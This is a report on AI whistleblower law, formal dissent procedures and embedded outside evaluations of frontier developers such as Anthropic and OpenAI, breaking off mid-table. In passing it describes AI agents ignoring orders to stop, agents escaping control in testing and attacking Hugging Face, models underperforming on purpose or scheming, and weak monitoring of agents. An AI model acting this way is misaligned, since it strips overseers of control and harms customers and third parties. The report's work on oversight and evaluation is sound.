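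The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Even a very large cyberattack would not qualify if a person directed it.

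Large developers must provide an internal reporting channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The developer must update the person who made the report every month, and brief its officers and directors every quarter on the reports and the company's response. AIWI pointed out that OpenAI's written policy does not mention either duty, so its staff may not know to expect monthly updates.

SB 53 lets an employee use the channel in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger or breach exists. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the law if the company punished them. The law also doesn't stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and it leaves out contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing.

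The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, citing alleged sex discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell from those facts whether her opposition contributed to the dismissal.

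The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. It covers breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. In November 2025 the EU launched a tool for securely reporting concerns about AI companies, as Transformer reported. Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities did not act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

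The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. According to AIWI, they could take a claim to open court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement, and could recover double back pay.

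The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and a supporter would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a much larger bipartisan draft, released by two House members in June, that also includes whistleblower protections. Support from both parties makes some federal protection plausible, but staff can't rely on it yet.

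### A launch that is lawful and reckless

Suppose Ines's company follows its safety framework exactly, publishes an accurate system card, and releases the agent on schedule. The company has broken no California law. Ines thinks the launch is reckless because customers will connect the agent to their payment systems and leave it running overnight. She writes to the state's attorney general, and the company fires her.

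As a safety researcher, she is probably a covered employee under SB 53. An agent that ignores an order to stop is arguably evading its user's control, so she might meet that condition too. But four harmless sessions are weak grounds for expecting more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident, so she would probably lose. A product engineer who wrote the same letter would probably have no protection under SB 53, because the engineer may not be a covered employee and there was no breach to report.

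Ines would be in a better position if she could show that the company had broken a commitment in its framework. For example, if the framework committed the company to testing whether agents obey an order to stop, and nobody ran the test, any employee could report that. Staff therefore have a good reason to read their company's framework closely, but the company also has a reason to promise less in it.

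Other American laws have a lower threshold for protection. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) cites rules protecting railway workers who report a hazardous safety condition in good faith, and federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public. Neither group has to show that anyone broke the law or that 50 people might be hurt. A Colorado bill quoted by LawAI would have protected AI workers in the same way, "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law".

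The federal bill would move AI closer to that standard because its definition of a violation includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Ines would have a reasonable case if she could explain what the agent might do to a payment system, but worry about the logs alone would make a poor one.

In the EU, the launch might be unlawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so Ines could argue that ignoring a known fault was a breach. The directive protects people who reasonably believed they were reporting a breach, even if they were wrong.

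Even if the law protects Ines from losing her job for making a report, the launch might still go ahead. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

### Formal dissent in nuclear regulation and spaceflight

Whistleblower law is written for cases where the employee and the company may become opponents. Some safety-critical organisations also have procedures that let colleagues disagree without anyone having to treat the disagreement as an accusation.

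The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, gives its own staff two channels for raising disagreements. An employee who is asked to concur in a document but disagrees with it can file a "non-concurrence". The employee's reasons and the managers' reply then stay with the document, so the person who signs it can read both. An employee who objects to an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, usually including someone the employee proposed, reviews it. A senior official then decides, and the employee can appeal.

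Michael Peck, a former senior inspector for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand newly identified earthquake hazards. A review panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. Although he lost, he received a detailed written answer from people outside his chain of managers, which is more than OpenAI promises. The procedure did not remove the fear of speaking up. An internal NRC study in 2018 described employees who believed that raising differing views had damaged their careers.

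NASA strengthened its procedure for handling dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the flight, engineers wanted images of the wing that a piece of foam had struck, but managers did not pursue them. Under NASA's formal dissent process, people who disagree set out the facts and both positions together, then take the dispute up one level at a time, to the head of the agency if necessary.

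In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither official appealed further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he made the decision knowing who disagreed with him and why.

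It is hard to tell whether such procedures prevent accidents. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but it had lost only two crews in the first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. NASA also changed its inspections and the fuel tank, so even a much longer safe record would be weak evidence of the dissent process's own effect.

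There is better evidence that formal dissent can bring a disagreement to a decision-maker intact, and Ines lacks a way to do that. AI developers could copy the non-concurrence rule with little effort by attaching written objections, and the replies to them, to the document that approves a launch. Her account of the four sessions would then reach the executives in her own words, if the company lets safety researchers file objections even when the launch doesn't need their signature.

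## Why developers hesitate to bring in outsiders

If Ines's objection reaches the executives in her own words, they could ask an external evaluator to look for the fault, or decide that their own staff understand the agent well enough. In public, the leading developers favour outside review. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessments in September 2026, and executives of six technology companies signed a White House pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

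In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss several of the reasons developers still hesitate and suggest remedies. They want developers to start hosting such assessments now, so they may be somewhat optimistic about how easily a company can overcome its worries.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An evaluator on site may overhear conversations, see systems unrelated to the review, or learn how the engineers approach a problem. Even if a contract forbids the evaluator to share this information, the evaluator still knows it.

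Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators only the permissions they need, logging their activity, lending them company laptops, and having lawyers check their notes. Evaluators could also accept a cooling-off period before joining a competitor. They compare this to a US rule that makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with banks they have supervised. But the bank rule is mainly meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer. It is also federal law, whereas California voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a private cooling-off agreement might be hard to enforce there.

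Developers reasonably worry that outsiders could expose their secrets, but they already accept a larger risk of this from their own staff, who can leave for competitors. Jacob Coxon, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

Some of the other remedies could damage the review. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Staff will probably tell evaluators less with a colleague watching. Few organisations can do this work, and barring simultaneous placements would make it harder for any of them to compare developers.

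Outside evaluators sometimes need to see a developer's trade secrets to assess a risk. If a company has found a new way to train agents to persist with difficult tasks, that method may be both its most valuable secret and the reason an agent ignores an order to stop. The company could let evaluators study the method and negotiate separately over what they publish.

### Security of access

Evaluators who test a model remotely need login details and a connection to the developer's systems. An attacker who broke into an evaluator's poorly protected systems might be able to steal the model or tamper with it, and this risk is greater the more access the evaluator has.

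This is a good reason to have evaluators work on site. Charnock and colleagues point to the European Central Bank, whose inspectors work in lockable rooms at the banks they inspect and can read the banks' systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts examine an opponent's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away. A developer could use either arrangement.

Remote testing can also be fairly in-depth. OpenAI has given several outside groups access to its models' written reasoning, which let them identify cases of a model deliberately underperforming or scheming. Developers therefore have a strong reason to refuse evaluators with careless security, but security concerns are a weak reason to refuse outside review altogether.

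### Staff time and delay

A review takes time from engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers. The early embedded assessments were small. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks, and its investigation at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, took six days on site. According to Mowshowitz, a larger one began in November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to host six people from the evaluator Apollo Research for four months. Even if each of the six kept one employee busy full-time, OpenAI would lose only two years of one person's work.

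The average employee's time is a poor measure of the burden, though, because evaluators want to talk to the few people who understand the training run, and the launch depends on them too. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison to handle requests. They expect the burden to be relatively heavier for evaluators, who may have to take staff off other work.

Delay is the more serious drawback for developers racing competitors, and it depends heavily on when the review starts. A review that begins after the company has announced a launch date can delay the launch by as long as the review takes. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for long enough before announcing it that the full review recommended by the EU code could have been completed in that time. Starting the review when internal use begins would therefore remove much of the delay.

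Evaluators may still find a flaw that takes a month to fix, and the company could blame them for the lost month even though the flaw was already there. Finding it later could cause more expense and delay. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Legal exposure and the Capital One report

A court may order a company to hand over documents produced by an outside review. Charnock and colleagues cite the precedent of Capital One, an American bank from which a hacker obtained personal data on about 100 million people in the United States in 2019. The bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One argued that the report was privileged because its lawyers had commissioned it for the litigation.

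In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give its customers' lawyers Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach. The court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons even if nobody had sued. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and it shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

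A safety review before a launch has an obvious business purpose, so a developer could rarely count on keeping it out of a lawsuit. The ruling also gives developers a reason to limit who sees the findings. Sending them to every engineer who could fix a fault is good for safety, but it may make the report harder to protect from disclosure. A company that launches after reading a written warning also can't easily claim it didn't know about the risk.

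Evaluators can agree to tell the developer about any legal demand for their records and to ask the court to limit who may read those records. Developers can check a draft for errors and publish a reply. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before publication. These clauses would reassure developers, but would also let them hide the findings the public most needs.

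Developers have good reason to fear that an outside review will expose them legally, but they can easily exaggerate the risk. If a developer's AI agent harms a customer, the customer's lawyers can ask for the developer's logs and emails whether or not an evaluator ever visited. Refusing a review avoids only the evidence the review itself would have created.

### The penalty for going first

A developer that invites outsiders in may look worse than a rival that doesn't, simply because people know more about it. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational harm while protecting those that refuse them.

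California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives executives some reason to worry that what they disclose will be used against them. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and its wider safety practices. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself had reported these cases to Bonta's office. The complaint also draws on the company's published research and disclosures. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

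Silence would probably not have kept OpenAI out of court, though executives elsewhere might conclude that it is safer not to look for problems. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October. Bonta also accuses the company of a lack of transparency.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. OpenAI has more reason to fear losing profits or a court order to change how it develops models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

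The penalty for being the first developer to invite outside review can also affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research stood by the findings of their OpenAI report, but told Reuters that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it.

The most reliable remedy would be a rule that applies to every developer. Without such a rule, evaluators can review several companies together, as METR did when it reported on four developers. A developer that goes first can also pressure its rivals to follow. OpenAI promised embedded assessments only after Anthropic had done so.

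### Pride, status and what outsiders know

Executives who dislike outside review usually give one of the reasons above, but they may also have reasons they don't recognise. "Not invented here" is the common name for a group's tendency to reject ideas because they come from outside. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen investigated it in a 1982 study of 50 research and development groups at a large American company. Performance tended to decline once a group's members had worked together for about five years on average, and these groups also communicated less with outsiders.

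Katz and Allen's study found a correlation, and it measured communication and performance more directly than prejudice. It also may not apply well to AI developers, because many of their teams are much younger than five years. A young team that has spent six months working late on one model could become just as closed, but the study's data do not show that.

Asking for help can also make a person look incompetent, inferior or dependent, and the psychologist Fiona Lee has argued that people avoid it for this reason. A head of safety who asks for a review by METR three weeks before a launch may seem to be admitting that the safety team can't do its job. The company could avoid this by making outside review automatic for certain deployments, so that nobody has to ask.

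Staff may also believe outsiders know less about the model than they do. This is usually true at the start of a review, but outsiders can still find things that insiders have missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US government testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own agents. METR said one of them would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. So outsiders know less partly because companies show them so little.

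Outside reviewers also have limits. In the OpenAI investigation, they had so much material and so little time that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

There is also evidence that managers sometimes make the opposite mistake. In 2003 Tanya Menon and Jeffrey Pfeffer published case studies of Xerox and the restaurant chain Fresh Choice, in which managers valued outside knowledge above their own colleagues'. Fresh Choice's managers had admired a competitor called Zoopa, but valued its knowledge less after Fresh Choice bought the company. Menon and Pfeffer suggested that learning from a colleague can lower a manager's status, because the two are competing for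 promotion. They also suggested that inside knowledge is easier to examine, so its faults are more visible, while outside knowledge seems rare and special.

Two cases can't show how common this is. But if it happens at AI developers, executives might ignore a warning from Ines and then take the same warning seriously from METR. They might also trust a clean report from a famous evaluator too much when it is based on a short test.

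### When a review pays for itself

A simple model shows why even a sensible developer might decline a review. The developer gains if

p × r × L > C + D + E

where p is the chance that the company has missed a serious flaw, r is the chance that outsiders would find it, and L is what the flaw would cost the developer. On the other side, C is the fee, D is the cost of delay and E is the cost of exposing secrets or creating legal evidence.

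In an invented example, p is 2%, r is 50% and L is $2 billion, so the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $20 million. The fee is $5 million, the delay costs $20 million and the exposure costs $10 million. The total cost is $35 million, so the company should decline.

Now suppose the flaw would do $10 billion of harm in total, with $2 billion falling on the developer and the other $8 billion on customers and strangers. Counting all the harm, the expected benefit of the review is $100 million, nearly three times its cost. The review is well worth doing for society, even though the company would expect to lose money on it. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and it is the strongest argument for not leaving the choice entirely to developers.

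The model also helps compare remedies. If starting earlier cut the cost of delay from $20 million to $4 million, the total cost would be $19 million and the review would just pay for itself. Restricting what evaluators see could make things worse. Suppose the company gave evaluators so little access that the $10 million of exposure disappeared but r fell to 10%. The benefit would be only $4 million, against a cost of $25 million, and executives could correctly argue that outside reviews aren't worth the money.

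The model assumes the company will fix whatever the outsiders find. If it did so only half the time, the benefits would halve. The model also leaves out false alarms, which take up time, and some benefits, such as fixes that protect later AI models and the extra care staff may take when they know outsiders will check their work.

Nobody knows p or r with much confidence either, and small changes in them matter when the possible harm is very large. With r again at 50%, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that does $1 trillion of damage would add $50 million to the expected benefit for society. It would add much less for the developer, which can't lose more than it owns.

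Finally, individuals within the company make the decision, and an executive whose reputation depends on an October launch may care much more about D than shareholders would.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

A developer that lets evaluators in must also decide what its staff may tell them. OpenAI faced a dispute over this in autumn 2026. On October 1 it announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions.

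Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and on an effort across several companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for pacing.

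All three had criticised the AI race in public. In September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, The Straits Times reported.

OpenAI first said that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and that some of the violations involved work with an outside evaluation organisation. It later told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond that work, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

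The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on October 8. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgave good-faith mistakes, and that it would not discuss the details in public.

The researchers describe three rather different conversations. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

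Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. According to the letter, he had checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had support from board members and executives.

Wang's case involved an executive's email. According to Wang, Financial Express reports, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive at once, and asked IT again. The three also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

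OpenAI has not told the public what information the researchers mishandled, which rules they broke, or what the further breach of trust was. It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave the researchers a fuller explanation than the one they describe, and whether anyone independent of management reviewed the evidence. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

OpenAI's statements and the accounts of Korbak and Balesni all say that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the dispute, and Wang accepts that she opened the email. The two sides disagree about how serious this conduct was and whether it was the real reason. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company might enforce a rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it.

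Employers have ordinary legal and privacy reasons not to discuss a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence against the company. But readers can't give much weight to an accusation OpenAI won't describe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that "mishandling information" could cover anything from a pretext to conduct no employer could tolerate.

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner has said that the accusation against him was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board.

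An independent lawyer could narrow the dispute without publishing any secrets by checking whether the rules were written down before the researchers acted, and whether OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things the same way.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out of working with METR. Instead, in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Korbak still thought the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised.

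### What staff will tell an evaluator

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI's remaining staff had to guess what they could safely say. In their letter, the researchers said that colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier, and asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

An unclear rule may affect people more than its author intends. Ines could lose her job if she tells an evaluator too much, but probably nobody will ever know if she tells them too little. She is safest answering only the questions she is asked, and the evaluators may not know to ask about overnight sessions.

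Rules about who may speak to assessors can have a similar effect. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, which helps when they already know whom they want to speak to. But an employee with a private worry would have to reveal themselves to management to discuss it with the assessors.

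Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management, and they list this among the risks to a company's intellectual property. Hearing these concerns may also be one of the best safety reasons to have evaluators on site, so a rule that prevents every unplanned conversation would protect secrets but make the review worse.

California's SB 53 protects certain reports employees make to the authorities or inside the company. A private evaluator such as METR is neither an authority nor part of the company, so an employee who tells METR about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

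Developers need some confidentiality rules, because employees shouldn't be free to hand over a training method whenever they feel uneasy. But developers could put in writing which subjects employees may discuss with evaluators, name someone to resolve doubtful cases within a day, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. They could also let any employee tell evaluators which records to ask for, without revealing what is in them. Ines could then suggest requesting the logs of every session that ran overnight, and the company would have to provide them or explain why not.

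## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator's access can range from a login for one model to a desk in the developer's office, and it largely determines which questions the evaluator can answer. For example, requesting logs helps only evaluators who have a right to see them. The developer and the evaluator must also agree on what the public may read afterwards.

### From a login to a desk in the office

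Remote testing is the shallowest common form of access. The developer connects the evaluator to a model, and the evaluator gives it tasks and records what it does. Most outside evaluations of frontier models have worked this way, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer can make remote tests more informative by sharing versions that customers never see. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it let biology and hacking specialists test early models with and without safeguards, which helped them separate what a model could do from what the safeguards blocked.

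Remote testing is a good way to prove that a model can do something dangerous, because one clear success is enough. Failing to get a dangerous result is much weaker evidence that the model can't produce one, since the testers may have chosen the wrong tasks or run out of time. Remote testing also reveals little about the company. A remote tester who thought to leave Ines's agent running overnight might reproduce the fault, but couldn't find out how often it had happened to the 50 engineers or what the agent was allowed to change on their computers.

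An evaluator may instead read the developer's risk report before the company removes sensitive passages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, would call this confirmation. The evaluator checks how the developer assessed the risk and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but doesn't apply its own methods. METR (2025) lists the evidence behind Anthropic's pilot risk report, which included the behaviour of models already in use and trials with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for example to check whether their tests detect the misbehaviour. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Because it had read the full text, it could also say whether Anthropic's redactions were appropriate.

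A reviewer may also find that a lab's argument fails. METR (2026) judged that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review did not show that the risk was high.

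Outside evaluators can sometimes contribute more by reviewing a developer's tests than by running another test themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Few outsiders could afford to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and spent several weeks sharing methods and results with outside reviewers. Their criticisms led OpenAI to change the final procedure. Any such review is limited because the developer chooses most of the evidence.

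Evaluators who use a questionnaire choose the questions. For example, they could ask in how many internal sessions last month an agent kept working after a user told it to stop. The company would have to count those sessions or admit that it doesn't. But the accuracy of an answer depends on the knowledge and honesty of the person who gives it. At Ines's company, an executive might truthfully write "none known", because by the time her warning reached him, it was only a line about instruction-following errors.

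Evaluators who work inside the company can check its answers against the logs. Charnock and colleagues describe this access, which includes internal systems, documents and staff, as comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks, or of senior alignment researchers. An evaluator who finds something odd can ask an engineer about it and look at other records the same day. This access lets them check whether the company follows its own policies, which remote testing can't establish. Evaluators still can't be sure that they have seen everything important.

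### How much confidence an audit deserves

Readers of an evaluator's report need to know how much the evaluator relied on the company's unverified claims. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this reliance. The levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies rather than how safe the model is, so a dangerous model could receive a high-level audit.

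At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues described this as the best practice at the time and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues wanted the leading developers to reach this level soon. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of these levels.

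Letting an evaluator work in the company's office therefore falls well short of the highest level. Ines is an employee and doesn't know what her executives have read. A company that wanted to hide a model or a training run could hide it from most of its staff, and an evaluator with the same access would miss it too. Ruling out deception would require evidence that the company couldn't selectively withhold, such as reliable records of everything its computers had done.

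Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, if evaluators cleared Ines's agent for sessions of up to an hour, the clearance should end when the company lets it run all night.

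### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, combined remote testing with questions about the companies themselves. From February 16 to March 16, METR could read the raw written reasoning of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also received non-public information about how fast the models were improving and how staff used them. Because METR was studying companies rather than product launches, it could include models that no customer had used and repeat the exercise on a regular schedule. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

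METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the joint public report. The companies had no right of approval over the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

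METR thus controlled its conclusions, but each company could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself, so the companies controlled much of the evidence that readers could see. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that nothing else important to those conclusions was missing, but readers cannot check this. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for them to take part, but it makes the report less useful to readers who want to know which company is the most careful.

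The companies had the right to withdraw silently, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left. The published findings could therefore be too favourable to the industry, and readers cannot estimate by how much. METR could fix this in the next round by naming every participant at the start.

### The first evaluators on site

In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own agents. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. An Anthropic employee initiated it separately from the Frontier Risk Report, though METR included some of the findings in that report.

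OpenAI's investigation that summer into the Hugging Face attack involved more people and less time. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research only two days on site, then invited them back twice. According to Charnock and colleagues, the researchers could not send their own prompts to the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. The three published their own report, with redactions.

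One person working for three weeks puts in about 15 person-days, and three people working for six days put in 18. That is enough time to investigate a narrow question, such as whether a particular monitor works or what happened in one incident, but not to assess how well a company with thousands of employees manages risk.

### Anthropic gives METR a permanent place inside

Anthropic announced the next, much larger arrangement on October 15, 2026. It said it had given six METR researchers company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's chief executive had committed the company to an ongoing arrangement.

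Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions: customer data, legally privileged communications, and details of model architecture. The last exception could sometimes matter for safety. Evaluators rely on reading a model's written reasoning, so they would want to know if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

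METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This should discourage Anthropic from interpreting the categories too broadly.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The phrase "independent evaluation" could therefore cover a report that Anthropic had the power to suppress. The company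 could avoid this confusion by stating the evaluator's tier beside every outside finding it cites.

### OpenAI signs four narrower agreements

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it more control than its new ones. Excerpts it published in November 2025 show that evaluators needed written approval before publishing their work. The contracts also treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. That restriction might only delay a report on a model about to go on sale, but it could keep a dangerous result secret for years if the model stays inside the company.

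On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator's access depends on its task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets common protocols for matters such as disputes, conversations with employees and publication.

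Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for undermining human control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The researchers can read relevant code and training records and prompt unfinished models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

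METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. METR can choose what to investigate within that run. Its second project, on monitoring, was still under discussion when OpenAI made the announcement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

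Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will check whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after the main training are good enough. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to study how test results affect release decisions in a follow-up in early 2027. Of all the planned work, this follow-up comes closest to tracing how a concern like Ines's gets from the evidence to the people who decide.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason to treat Goodfire as an examiner.

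The table compares the three OpenAI agreements that most resemble outside examinations with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
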